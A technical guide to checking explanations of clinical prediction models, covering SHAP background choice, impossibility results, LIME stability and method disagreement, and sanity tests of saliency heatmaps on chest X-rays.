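Suppose the ward model also receives medication orders. A doctor orders broad-spectrum antibiotics for a feverish patient, and the order has the longest bar in the chart, at 6 percentage points. In the training data, doctors mostly gave these drugs to patients they suspected of having sepsis. The order is therefore a sign of a doctor's concern, which the lab values may not reflect. Cancelling it would probably lower the displayed risk but leave the infection untreated. The insulin prescription in the simulation by Carriero and colleagues was misleading in a similar way.

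A doctor who uses a SHAP bar to choose what to treat makes two inferences, and either can fail. The first is that changing the feature would move the prediction in the direction the bar suggests. Kumar and colleagues show with a simple curve that this can be false. Suppose a model's predicted risk is lowest at a potassium of 4.2 and rises on both sides. A patient at 4.2 gets a negative score for potassium because his risk is below average. Any change in his potassium would raise the predicted risk, but someone might read the negative score as a sign that a little more potassium would lower it.

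She also assumes that a lower prediction means a lower risk for the patient, but changing the version of SHAP can't turn an association into a treatment effect. The mistake is easy to make because researchers call the version that fills in missing features independently "interventional". Janzing and colleagues say that they mean an intervention on a program's inputs, and that they make no claim about causes in the outside world.

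### What the impossibility results prove

Models A and B had identical SHAP charts but responded differently to a change in blood pressure. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; published in *PNAS* in 2024) proves that such pairs always exist once models are flexible enough. The theorem covers SHAP and any other attribution method that is complete (its scores add up to the prediction minus the average prediction) and linear (if the model is a sum of separate curves, one per feature, each feature's score depends only on its own curve).

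They consider someone who wants to use the scores to choose between two descriptions of the model near one patient, for example that risk rises with creatinine or that it falls. The theorem needs two assumptions:

- The background data include values of the feature outside the neighbourhood of interest. A single training patient is enough.
- The type of model is flexible enough to have any shape near the patient and a different one further away. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition.

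Under these assumptions, no rule for reading the scores is guaranteed to beat guessing. If a rule recognises at least 90% of the models in which a feature matters, it will be right at most 10% of the time on some models in which the feature doesn't matter.

The proof leaves the model unchanged near the patient and alters it elsewhere. This changes the average prediction and therefore the patient's score, which can be set to any value. Similarly, using the intensive-care background cut creatinine's score from 0.24 to 0.09 without changing how the model processed the patient's data.

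This result describes the worst case, in which the reader knows only the scores. The scores might be more informative on real models, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments. They trained ten neural networks on each of eight public datasets, five of tables and three of images. They checked whether the scores showed which way to change a feature to raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP performed about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. On tables, simpler methods that examine only inputs close to the case sometimes did much better.

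None of the datasets contained patient records, and all the models were neural networks, whereas hospitals often use boosted trees or regressions for tabular data. The theorem doesn't apply to linear models, which may be why SHAP did so well in the loan experiment of Chen and colleagues, which used a logistic regression. Even so, people who draw conclusions from SHAP values now have to justify doing so. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials whose researchers concluded from Shapley values near zero that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the survival comparison, which doesn't follow in general.

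Joao Marques-Silva and Xuanxiang Huang object to SHAP because exact Shapley values can rank irrelevant features above relevant ones, which they proved in *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023). They call a feature irrelevant to a prediction if it belongs to no minimal set of features whose values guarantee that prediction.

*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives a two-feature example in which the feature that determines a prediction gets a Shapley value of zero. The clinical labels used here are added. A score gives 1 point to every patient on dialysis. Patients not on dialysis get 1.5 points if their potassium is high and −0.5 if it is normal. All four combinations are equally common, so the average score is 0.75. For a dialysis patient with high potassium, dialysis alone determines the score of 1. But its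 Shapley value is zero, because adding dialysis before potassium raises the expected score by 0.25 and adding it after potassium lowers it by 0.25. Potassium, which doesn't affect the score of anyone on dialysis, gets the entire 0.25 difference between this patient's score and the average. The features are independent, so changing how the software fills in missing values wouldn't help.

SHAP is meant to explain why a prediction departs from the average, not to identify which features guarantee that prediction. Across all patients, high potassium does raise the expected score, so the SHAP values are mathematically defensible. But a doctor who sees a zero next to "dialysis" could still wrongly conclude that dialysis made no difference. These examples are constructed, and *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* leaves open how often real models behave like this.

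The critics now think the fault lies only in the value function, and have proposed a different one. *The Explanation Game* (2025) and the 2026 paper give a group of features credit only if fixing its values guarantees the prediction. Dialysis would get all the credit and potassium none. But these scores no longer divide up the patient's risk, and when the risk is continuous, someone has to decide how small a change to ignore. Checking a guarantee also means reasoning about every possible input, which can be slow for a large model.

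Suppose the hospital retrains the creatinine model and the new version uses urea instead. Every patient gets the same prediction, but independent filling now assigns the 0.24 to urea rather than creatinine. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are correlated, no ranking can at once reflect the model, stay the same after retraining and put every feature in order. In a survey of 77 public datasets, 68% showed this kind of instability. A team can explain one model and accept that the order may change with retraining, or average over many models and report ties between interchangeable features.

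Changing the type of model can have a similar effect. In *Commentary on explainable artificial intelligence methods*, Salih, Raisi-Estabragh and colleagues (2023) trained four kinds of model to identify heart attacks among 1,500 people. The models were about equally accurate, but body-mass index ranked third in one and last in two others. A ranking like this describes a particular model and is weak evidence about what matters in the disease.

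### Checks to run before using a chart

The team should first check that it can state exactly what the chart shows. It should record the number of background patients, where and when the hospital collected their data, how the software filled in missing features, the software version, and the chart's scale. Padmanabhan and colleagues note that SHAP charts may use either probabilities or log-odds, and a bar of 0.5 on the log-odds scale does not mean 50 percentage points.

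The team should then vary the background data. A ward nurse probably compares a patient with others on the ward, so ward patients are a sensible default. The team can then repeat the calculation with patients of similar age or with the same diagnosis. The scores should change somewhat because the comparison has changed. If the top-ranked feature also changes, the team needs to label the chart prominently with its comparison group, for example "compared with general ward patients in 2025".

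Strongly correlated features should share a bar. Aas and colleagues propose adding up the scores within each group of dependent features. A single bar for "kidney markers" would show 0.24 with either way of filling in, and it would remain after a retraining that replaced creatinine with urea. Clinicians should help choose the groups, and the team should settle on them before looking at individual charts. Grouping doesn't solve the background problem, since the kidney bar would still fall to 0.09 with intensive-care patients as the background.

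Computing SHAP values with both independent and conditional filling shows where correlation affects the chart. A feature like urea, which scores zero with independent filling but well above zero with conditional filling, is probably a stand-in for something else the model uses. If the two versions still rank different groups first after grouping, the chart is suitable for developers but shouldn't be used at the bedside.

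Finally, the team should compare the bars with how the model's output changes when its inputs change. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding what one wants to know and then running the model repeatedly on altered inputs. Their guarantee can require many runs. For ten features, detecting at least 90% of the models that respond to a small change takes about 20,000 runs, even if the model's output can't jump suddenly. Checking a single prediction takes far fewer. For the patient in the example, entering a normal creatinine lowers the predicted risk from 0.40 to 0.10 and entering a normal urea changes nothing, whichever background the team has chosen.

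## Checking LIME, and what to do when methods disagree

Entering a normal creatinine to see whether the prediction falls is a small experiment on the model. LIME runs thousands of such experiments, changing many inputs at once, and summarises the results as a short list of weighted features. The list depends partly on random numbers, so running LIME twice on the same patient can give different explanations.

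### The algorithm

For a table of patient data, LIME works in five steps:

1. Create altered copies of the patient, often 1,000 or 5,000 of them, with new values for the lab results and vital signs.
2. Run the model on every copy and record the predictions.
3. Weight each copy by how closely it resembles the real patient.
4. Choose a few features and fit a linear regression to the predictions, with the closest copies counting most.
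5. Show the regression's coefficients as the explanation.

For text, each copy lacks some of the words, and for images some patches are grey. Ribeiro and colleagues write the procedure as a search for the best simple model g:

ξ(x) = argmin over g of [ L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g) ]

L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) [ f(z) − g(z′) ]², where πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

Here x is the patient, f is the black-box model, and Ω(g) is a penalty that keeps g short, for example by ruling out more than five features. L measures how badly g matches f near the patient. The sum runs over the altered copies z, and z′ is the simplified form of each copy that g receives. D is the distance between a copy and the patient, and σ is the width of the neighbourhood. A copy at distance σ has a weight of 0.37, and one at 2σ has 0.02.

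A positive coefficient for lactate means that, among copies similar to the patient, those with higher lactate tended to get higher predictions.

### Where the errors come from

LIME draws new copies on every run, so it fits the regression to different data each time. Ribeiro and colleagues called LIME "fairly robust to sampling noise" because distant copies get little weight. Later experiments with complex models don't support this.

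The width σ also affects the explanation. Suppose a model uses only lactate. Its prediction is 10% up to a lactate of 2, rises by 10 percentage points per unit to 30% at 4, and stays there. The patient's lactate is 3. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose LIME makes only five copies of the patient, with lactates of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. If the neighbourhood is narrow and only the copies at 2, 3 and 4 count, the regression finds a slope of 10 points per unit, which is correct. If all five count equally, the flat stretches at either end pull the slope down to 6.

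But in a narrow neighbourhood fewer copies influence the regression, so its coefficients vary more from run to run. Visani, Bagli and Chesani (2020) showed in *OptiLIME* that widening the neighbourhood made the explanations more stable, but they matched the model less well. In their software, the user sets a minimum quality of fit, and the program searches for the widest neighbourhood that achieves it. They tried it on a model that predicts death within 20 years, using data on 14,407 people. LIME needed a narrower neighbourhood for one 49-year-old than for a 65-year-old, probably because the model was less linear around the 49-year-old, so the younger person's explanation was less stable.

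By default, LIME also applies a penalty that shrinks the coefficients, and in a narrow neighbourhood it can shrink them almost to zero. This may be why *GLIME* (2023) found that, at narrow widths, LIME's simple model explained almost none of the variation in an image model's predictions, even with 2,048 copies.

With many features, no width works well, because every copy is about equally far from the patient. In *Statistical stability indices for LIME*, Visani, Bagli and colleagues (2020) applied LIME to a loan model with 100 variables, and almost all the variables looked equally important. They cut the number to 20 before continuing.

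The copies may also be unlike any real patient, because LIME usually draws each feature separately. SHAP has the same problem when it fills in features independently. *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?* (2024) points out that a biased model can also be deliberately disguised so that explanations from either method make it look harmless.

Finally, a straight line may describe the model poorly near this patient, and the usual bar chart doesn't show this. Ribeiro and colleagues suggested telling users how well the line fits. The usual measure is R², the share of the variation in the copies' predictions that the line reproduces. A hospital should ask for it, but a line with a good R² can still have the wrong slope. In the lactate example, the line through all five copies has an R² of 0.90, which Visani and colleagues consider reasonable, yet its slope is 40% too low. LIME's bars also don't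 add up to the gap between this prediction and the average one, so Padmanabhan and colleagues warn that readers can't easily check whether the explanation is complete.

### Rerunning LIME

The simplest check is to run LIME 20 times on the same patient and compare the top-five lists. Twenty lists make 190 pairs. The overlap of a pair, known as the Jaccard index, is the number of features on both lists divided by the number on either:

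J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Two lists that share three features contain seven different features between them, so they score 3/7, or 0.43. Sharing four gives 0.67, and sharing two gives 0.25. The patient's score is the average over all the pairs.

Zafar and Khan (2019), in *DLIME*, ran LIME ten times for one patient from each of three small medical datasets. *S-LIME* (2021) reports 20 runs per patient, for a different set of breast cancer data and for the intensive-care records of 15,309 patients, 1,221 of whom developed sepsis. Zafar and Khan's results are in the first six rows:

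| Data | Model | Average overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | Random forest | 0.91 |
| Breast cancer | Neural network | 0.42 |
| Liver disease | Random forest | 0.82 |
| Liver disease | Neural network | 0.45 |
| Hepatitis | Random forest | 0.84 |
| Hepatitis | Neural network | 0.61 |
| Breast cancer (30 features) | Random forest | 0.59 |
| Sepsis, patient 1 | Neural network | 0.26 |
| Sepsis, patient 2 | Neural network | 0.18 |

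Explanations of the neural networks were much less stable. For the sepsis model, two runs typically shared only one or two of their five features, and their top feature matched only 37% of the time for one patient and 31% for the other. That model had 600 inputs (25 measurements at each of 24 time points), and LIME used 1,000 copies. Because each row describes a single patient, these figures show how bad the problem can get but can't establish how common it is.

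The overlap score ignores order and sign. In the 30-feature breast cancer data, two runs had the same top feature 61% of the time and the same top two every time, so when the top feature differed, the first two had swapped places. A changed sign is more serious, because the feature then appears to raise the risk in one run and lower it in the next. The score is also inflated for models with few features. With seven features, any two top-five lists must share at least three.

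Visani and colleagues instead propose two indices. The first is the average share of features that two runs have in common, and the second is how often the confidence intervals for a feature's coefficient overlap between runs. They ran LIME ten times for one borrower in an Italian loan dataset. Both indices were high with well-chosen settings, but a poor choice of width and penalty produced completely different explanations from run to run.

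A team with a low score can make more copies, which S-LIME does automatically. Before it adds a feature to the list, it tests whether the best candidate leads the runner-up by more than chance would explain, and if not, it makes more copies. If the lead is half as large as it needs to be, the test needs about four times as many copies. With up to 100,000 copies, the overlap for the two sepsis patients rose to 1.00 and 0.78. Features that still swap places are probably tied, and the chart should show them as tied.

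Fixing the software's random seed makes every run identical, but this only hides the variation. DLIME removes the randomness by using real patients from the same cluster in place of altered copies, so its explanations overlap perfectly from run to run. But Zafar and Khan divided each dataset into just two clusters, which can make the neighbourhood very large.

A more stable explanation is not necessarily more accurate, either. *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models* (2021) compared LIME, SHAP and a third method on two kinds of readable model, logistic regression and naive Bayes. LIME was the least stable of the three but the most accurate.

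Rerunning LIME on the same patient data doesn't show whether a small change in the data would change the explanation. In *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) tested this by searching for the small change to an input that would alter its explanation most. LIME and SHAP gave stable explanations for a linear classifier, but their explanations for a neural network varied considerably between neighbouring points. When faint noise was added to images of handwritten digits, the predicted probability barely moved, but LIME's explanation sometimes changed dramatically. Some of that change may have come from the random copies LIME makes of the input. A hospital team should therefore first check that LIME gives a stable explanation when rerun on the same data, then vary each lab value within its measurement error and check whether the list of important features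 changes.

### When two methods disagree

Padmanabhan and colleagues print SHAP and LIME charts for the same low-risk patient in a heart disease dataset. In the SHAP chart, the type of chest pain lowers the risk most, by 0.15. In the LIME chart, it lowers the risk by only 0.02, and the absence of angina during exercise lowers it most, by 0.13. In both charts, the patient's ST slope, a measurement from an exercise ECG, raises the risk.

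Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies, and 21 said they had often run into conflicts like this. From the interviews they derived six measures. Four compare two top-k lists by the share of features that:

- appear on both lists
- also have the same rank
- also have the same sign
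- have both the same rank and the same sign

The remaining two measures compare how the methods order a chosen set of features. One uses a rank correlation, and the other uses the share of feature pairs that both methods put in the same order. The measure of shared features divides by the length of the list, so two top-five lists with three features in common score 0.6. Dividing by the seven distinct features across both lists would give 0.43.

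Krishna and colleagues then applied LIME, KernelSHAP and four gradient-based methods, which use the model's internal sensitivity to each input, to nonmedical data on criminal defendants, loans, news articles and photographs. For a neural network that rated defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations in multiple cases. For news articles, most pairs agreed on the rank of fewer than 10% of the top 11 words. Random sampling can't explain these conflicts, because the researchers used enough samples that adding more made little difference.

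They also showed conflicting explanations to 25 people, most of whom had used explanation methods at work. Participants chose KernelSHAP in 66.7% of the disagreements that involved it. Common reasons for their choices were a method's theory or publication date (33%) and their own intuition about the case (32%). Of the 14 participants who had encountered such disagreements at work, only two suggested measuring which explanation was more faithful.

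Studies of health records have found similar conflicts. *Explainable AI for clinical and remote health applications* (2022) describes a cancer survival model for which SHAP and LIME both ranked distant metastasis first, but SHAP ranked lymph-node involvement second and LIME ranked the tumour's behaviour second. *Elucidating Discrepancy in Explanations of Predictive Models Developed using EMR* (2023) compared SHAP, regression coefficients and a third method on hospital records and also found differences. Regression coefficients describe only the regression model, so some of those differences may come from the models rather than the explanation methods.

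Two methods can disagree without either being wrong. In the made-up lactate model, suppose that lactates of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 are equally common among the background patients. The average prediction is then 20%, the same as this patient's, so SHAP gives lactate a score of zero. LIME with a narrow neighbourhood gives it a slope of 10 percentage points per unit of lactate. The results differ because SHAP compares this patient's prediction with the average, while LIME estimates how the prediction would change with a different lactate.

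Clinicians may not regard disagreement between methods as a fault. Rahman and colleagues showed 14 intensive-care interviewees two patient cases, each with explanations from two methods. In one case, only one method listed the vital sign that had triggered the alarm. In the other, both methods listed it but ranked it differently. Three interviewees said that different explanations can lead to the same clinical decision. One doctor judged a method by its plausibility, preferring it because it fitted the doctor's own view of the case.

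Their tolerance makes sense for an alert that sends someone to examine the patient, since the examination will happen whichever reason is on the screen. The same tolerance would be dangerous if the reason determined the treatment. Every alert in the interviews was also correct, so a conflicting reason could not have exposed a mistake.

### Choosing a response

Averaging SHAP's zero for lactate with LIME's slope of 10 gives a number that measures neither what SHAP measures nor what LIME measures. In interviews by Krishna and colleagues, 24 of 25 data scientists thought that scores from different methods were not directly comparable. Averaging makes sense across reruns of a single method, where it works much like adding copies.

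A better way to choose a method is to test its faithfulness. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) did this in *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models* for nine combinations of model and task, using hospital records. They removed the features that each method rated important, which should change the prediction a lot if the method is faithful, and then those it rated unimportant, which should change it little. Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's responses as the inputs move from reference values to the patient's, beat LIME in all nine combinations and KernelSHAP in seven. LIME did worse than randomly chosen features in three, perhaps partly because it had only 200 copies per patient.

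Fan and colleagues also call LIME and KernelSHAP computationally infeasible, because explaining the predictions for 137,778 patients would take an estimated 64 hours with LIME and 300 with KernelSHAP. That is roughly two and eight seconds per patient, which would hardly matter at the bedside.

Most methods' results varied with the model and the task, so a team has to run the test on its own model. It should also choose the method before looking at individual charts, or it will tend to pick the one whose charts look most sensible. The test is imperfect because, like LIME, it creates unrealistic patients when it removes features.

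Another option is to show only the features on which the methods agree. For the heart patient, that might leave just the ST slope. Padmanabhan and colleagues think agreement should increase confidence in a feature, which is reasonable when the methods are likely to fail in different ways. This often isn't true of LIME and KernelSHAP, which both fit a linear model to altered copies of the case and differ mainly in how they weight the copies. Unrealistic copies that distort one explanation will probably distort the other. Krishna and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.90 between the two methods on photographs, but this may be due more to their shared design than to their accuracy.

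Developers can also produce agreement on purpose. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) describes a way to train a model so that explanation methods agree about it, and developers can adjust how much disagreement remains. A clinician looking at two matching charts couldn't tell whether both were faithful or the developers had trained for a match. Filtering by agreement also discards any feature that only one method detects, which might be a shortcut.

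If no method passes both the rerun test and the faithfulness test, the team should leave the explanation out of the clinical display. Developers can still use the conflicting lists to decide which inputs to change by hand, such as the heart patient's type of chest pain and exercise-induced angina.

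## Testing heatmaps on medical images

A developer can check the ward model by entering a normal creatinine, but can't do the same with an X-ray because no single pixel has a normal value. Explanations of image models are usually heatmaps, also called saliency maps, which colour the regions that supposedly mattered most to the prediction. Some of the algorithms that produce these maps give nearly the same result for an untrained model as for a trained one.

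### How the algorithms work

An image model converts the pixel values x into a score S for each finding, such as pneumothorax. The simplest heatmap displays the gradient of that score:

E(x) = ∂S/∂x

The gradient measures how much the score S would change if each pixel became slightly brighter. The map is usually speckled, because neighbouring pixels can have quite different gradients. It can also miss important evidence. If the edge of a collapsed lung is already so clear that making it clearer wouldn't raise the score, the gradient there is close to zero.

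SmoothGrad reduces the speckle by adding random noise to many copies of the image and averaging their maps. Integrated gradients deals with the missing evidence. It starts from a baseline image x̄, typically all zeros, fades in the real image and adds up the gradients along the way:

E(x) = (x − x̄) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(x̄ + α(x − x̄))/∂x dα

The pixel scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the image and its output for the baseline. The baseline therefore plays the same role as SHAP's background data, and choosing it matters just as much. The factor (x − x̄) gives a score of zero to any pixel that equals the baseline. With a black baseline, the trapped air of a pneumothorax can get only very small scores because it is nearly black on an X-ray.

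Grad-CAM works on the network's last convolutional layer instead of on the pixels. By that layer the network has reduced the image to a small grid of cells, and for each cell it records how strongly it found each of several hundred learned patterns. Grad-CAM gives every pattern a weight and adds up the weighted patterns:

αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢ Σⱼ ∂S/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

heatmap = ReLU( Σₖ αₖ Aᵏ )

Here Aᵏᵢⱼ is the strength of pattern k in cell (i, j), Z is the number of cells, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Suppose there are only two patterns, a fine bright line with a weight of 0.5 and a broad shadow with a weight of −0.2. A cell with a line strength of 4 and a shadow strength of 1 gets 0.5 × 4 − 0.2 × 1 = 1.8. A cell with no line and a shadow strength of 3 gets −0.6, which becomes zero. The radiologist therefore can't use the heatmap to distinguish a region that counted against a pneumothorax from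 one that had no effect.

Researchers often test three related methods as well: guided backpropagation, Guided Grad-CAM and XRAI. Guided backpropagation produces a gradient map, discarding negative gradients as it works back through the network. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies that map by the Grad-CAM map, and XRAI groups integrated-gradients scores by image region.

### The size of a Grad-CAM cell

For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, the last layer of a typical network has 7 by 7 cells. The software stretches this grid over the whole film and smooths it, so the heatmap looks much more detailed than it is. On a chest film 35 cm wide, each cell is 5 cm wide.

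Suppose a square nodule 3 cm across lies entirely inside one cell, and Grad-CAM highlights exactly that cell. Overlap is usually measured as the area shared by the nodule and the highlighted region, divided by the total area they cover together. The nodule covers 9 cm² and the cell 25 cm², so the overlap is at most 9/25, or 0.36, even though Grad-CAM could not have produced a better map.

A more lenient measure, the hit rate, requires only that the map's brightest point fall inside the lesion. That point is normally near the centre of the cell, so the 3 cm nodule would count as a hit anywhere in the cell, but a 2 cm nodule in the corner would count as a miss.

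### Randomising the weights

The simplest test of a heatmap, which doesn't require a radiologist, is to destroy what the model has learned and see whether the map changes. If the map explains the trained model, it should. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output backwards, and compared the new maps with the original. They used networks trained on everyday photographs, handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. The maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed, but guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM produced almost the same map even when the network was completely random.

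They also trained networks to memorise shuffled labels. These networks could only guess on new images, yet guided backpropagation still highlighted most of the digit. If an explanation of CT diagnoses stayed the same after the network was retrained on randomly assigned diagnoses, it wouldn't explain how the scans relate to the diagnoses.

Part of the reason is that some methods respond to edges. In a network with a single layer, the gradient at a pixel depends on which filters are active around it. That pattern is constant across a uniform area and changes at an edge, whatever the weights are. Adebayo and colleagues got strikingly similar pictures from an edge detector, an image-processing tool that uses no model. A chest film is full of edges, including the ribs, the heart and the border of a collapsed lung, so a radiologist could easily mistake a map of edges for a sensible explanation.

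Arun, Gaw and colleagues ran the randomisation test on eight saliency methods, using two sets of chest X-rays, in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (2020; published in *Radiology: Artificial Intelligence* in 2021). A method passed if randomising the whole network changed its map at least as much as switching to a different patient did. Five of the eight methods failed on pneumothorax and two failed on pneumonia, while Grad-CAM passed on both.

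It also passes the randomisation test on a newer type of network, the vision transformer, which divides the image into patches. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, tested it on a vision transformer and on DenseNet-121, a widely used convolutional network. Randomising only the final classification layer left almost no correlation between the original and new maps (0.03 for DenseNet-121 and −0.13 for the transformer).

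Whether a method passes can depend on how the test is run. Guided backpropagation failed in 2018 but passed on both sets of chest X-rays. XRAI and integrated gradients failed on both sets, but passed the sensitivity test in *Gradient-Based Saliency Maps Are Not Trustworthy Visual Explanations* (Venkatesh, Mutasa and colleagues, 2024), which used musculoskeletal images. When Adebayo and colleagues tested integrated gradients, the correlation with the original fell to zero if they kept the plus and minus signs, but stayed high if they dropped the signs from the same maps. A team should therefore compare the maps in the form that clinicians will see, and set the pass mark beforehand.

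*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the result also depends on the images. If a picture contains one object on a plain background, a trained network's map and a random network's map may both outline the object, and the trained network's map may still be right. The paper proposes using images with two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and training a separate model to recognise each. Guided backpropagation passes this version of the test, which seems fairer. A hospital can approximate it by comparing the maps for two findings on one film, such as a pneumothorax at the top of the lung and fluid at the bottom. If the maps look the same, at least one of them fails to show where its finding is.

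Passing the test may also mean little. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) suggests that random weights make a network less smooth and its gradients noisier, so a map might change only because it has become noisier. Random speckle would pass too if it changed with the weights, so a pass doesn't show that a map is right. The test can still rule methods out, which is the use Adebayo and colleagues proposed for it.

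### Retraining the model

If a vendor retrains an X-ray model on the same data, its accuracy may stay the same while its heatmaps change. Arun and colleagues trained the same network twice and compared the heatmaps by structural similarity, a measure that is 1 for identical images and 0 for images with nothing in common. On pneumothorax, the methods ranged from 0.18 for SmoothGrad to 0.64 for XRAI. The outputs of two networks trained to outline the pneumothorax had a similarity of 0.98. When the second network was of a different type, XRAI still scored highest among the heatmap methods, but its similarity fell to 0.49.

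Heatmaps may be less repeatable for vision transformers. *Attention-based Saliency Maps Improve Interpretability of Pneumothorax Classification* (2023) reports that Grad-CAM maps from two training runs of the same transformer scored 0.12 for similarity, while maps based on the transformer's attention weights scored 0.57.

Low repeatability doesn't prove that the maps are wrong, because two equally accurate models may use different parts of the image. High repeatability is even weaker evidence that the maps are right. XRAI was the most repeatable method in the study by Arun and colleagues, but it had failed the randomisation test, and a method that depends little on the weights will draw similar maps for two sets of weights. An edge detector doesn't use the weights at all, so it would score a perfect 1.

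Small changes to an image can also change the prediction without a matching change in the map, or the reverse. In *Revisiting Trustworthiness of Saliency Methods in Radiology AI*, Zhang, Chao and colleagues (2024) altered chest X-rays and brain MRI scans very slightly, sometimes to change the prediction and sometimes to change the map. If a map tracks the model, the two should change together, so they measured the correlation between the change in the prediction and the change in the map. On chest X-rays, the highest correlation among seven methods was 0.25 for images altered to change the prediction and 0.12 for images altered to change the map. Two radiologists who looked at 270 pairs of images picked out the altered one less than 45% of the time.

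These alterations were deliberate, so the results show how badly maps can fail rather than how often they fail in routine work. But Zhang and colleagues also tested a commercial prototype without access to its internals. Altered images cut its AUROC by 8.6% without affecting its heatmap. A hospital usually can't randomise or retrain a product it has bought, but it may be able to test the product with altered images.

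### Comparing the map with the lesion

Most medical studies of heatmaps test whether the heatmaps highlight the disease. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2022) is the most careful comparison of heatmaps with radiologists. Two radiologists outlined ten findings on a test set of 668 chest X-rays from 500 patients. Three others then outlined the same findings to show how well radiologists agree with each other. The team compared heatmaps from seven methods with these outlines, including Grad-CAM, integrated gradients and occlusion, which covers one part of the image at a time.

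Grad-CAM with DenseNet-121 was generally the best combination, but its average overlap was 26.6% lower than the radiologists' and its hit rate 29.4% lower. It did worst on lung lesions, where its overlap was 76.2% lower, and generally did poorly on small or irregular shapes. For consolidation, which often fills a large area, its overlap was 56.1% higher than the radiologists'. Accurate predictions didn't guarantee accurate maps. The model detected tubes, pacemakers and other devices with an AUROC of 0.969, but the heatmap's brightest point fell on the device only 36% of the time.

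Saporta and colleagues suspect that coarse maps cause some of these failures, since they enlarged Grad-CAM's 14-by-14 grid to about 2,000 by 2,000 pixels. The reference outlines are also uncertain. The radiologists' highest overlap with them was 0.72, for an enlarged heart.

For comparison, Arun and colleagues averaged the lesion outlines of all the training patients into a single map and used it for every new patient. This average map can't explain anything, because it takes no account of the patient or the model. On pneumothorax it scored 0.142 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and the eight heatmap methods scored between 0.024 and 0.224. XRAI was the only method significantly better than the average map on either disease. A network trained to outline the pneumothorax scored 0.404, and the team recommends using such a network when the purpose is to locate the disease.

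The table gives results for three of the tests, with pneumothorax first and pneumonia second. A method needed a similarity above 0.5 to pass the retraining test.

| Method | Changes with random weights | Similar after retraining | Beats the average lesion map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | Fail / pass | Fail / fail | Fail / fail |
| SmoothGrad | Fail / pass | Fail / fail | Fail / fail |
| Integrated gradients | Fail / fail | Fail / fail | Fail / fail |
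| Grad-CAM | Pass / pass | Fail / pass | Fail / fail |
| Guided backpropagation | Pass / pass | Fail / pass | Fail / fail |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Pass / pass | Pass / pass | Fail / fail |
| XRAI | Fail / fail | Pass / pass | Pass / pass |

Heatmaps from newer networks still locate findings less accurately than radiologists do. On 520 findings that radiologists had also located, Chapagai and colleagues report a Grad-CAM hit rate of 58% for DenseNet-121 and 38% for the vision transformer, against 89% for the radiologists. On X-rays from two hospitals in Hanoi, the rates for the two networks fell to 33% and 22%. The transformer's Grad-CAM maps also had little in common with its LIME and SHAP maps, so Grad-CAM may be poorly suited to that type of network.

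Heatmaps for three-dimensional scans have scored very poorly in one study and very well in another. In *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images*, a radiologist rated 150 Grad-CAM maps from a three-dimensional network. Only 37 marked the right slice, and none marked the core of the lesion. *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, by contrast, reports an average overlap of 0.72 and a hit rate of 91% on 912 lung CT images. A localisation score published for one model is therefore a poor guide to how well the same method will do with another.

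### Can overlap measure faithfulness?

If the X-ray model relies on chest drains, a faithful map would get a low overlap score, because much of a drain lies outside the lesion. Overlap with the lesion therefore measures plausibility. Arun and colleagues acknowledge this and add that a model may use features that no outline could contain, such as signs that the film came from a portable machine.

Saporta and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by imagining good and bad models paired with good and bad heatmap methods. Poor overlap could come from a good method that exposes a bad model, a bad method that misrepresents a good model, or a bad method applied to a bad model. The score can't distinguish these cases, so a hospital might reject a sound model because of a faulty map.

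Developers can also train a model so that its maps fall on the lesions. This raises the overlap score, but *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (2026) argues that a higher score doesn't show that the maps have become more faithful.

One answer is to test heatmaps only on cases where the model demonstrably relies on the lesion. *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models* (2026) takes chest X-rays on which experts have marked the evidence for a finding, edits the marked region and keeps the case only if the edit changes the model's answer. In these cases a faithful map should include the region, so a map that misses it is wrong. But this selection excludes cases where the model ignores the lesion, which are the ones where a developer most needs a faithful map.

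### Removing the marked region

A removal test, like the one Fan and colleagues ran on hospital records, measures faithfulness more directly. For images, the software removes the most highlighted parts first and records how quickly the model's confidence falls. The test needs a control because covering any part of an image can lower the model's confidence. Suppose covering the red area at the top of the right lung cuts the X-ray model's prediction from 91% to 40%, but covering an equally large area elsewhere cuts it to 45%. The drop to 40% is then only weak evidence that the map is faithful.

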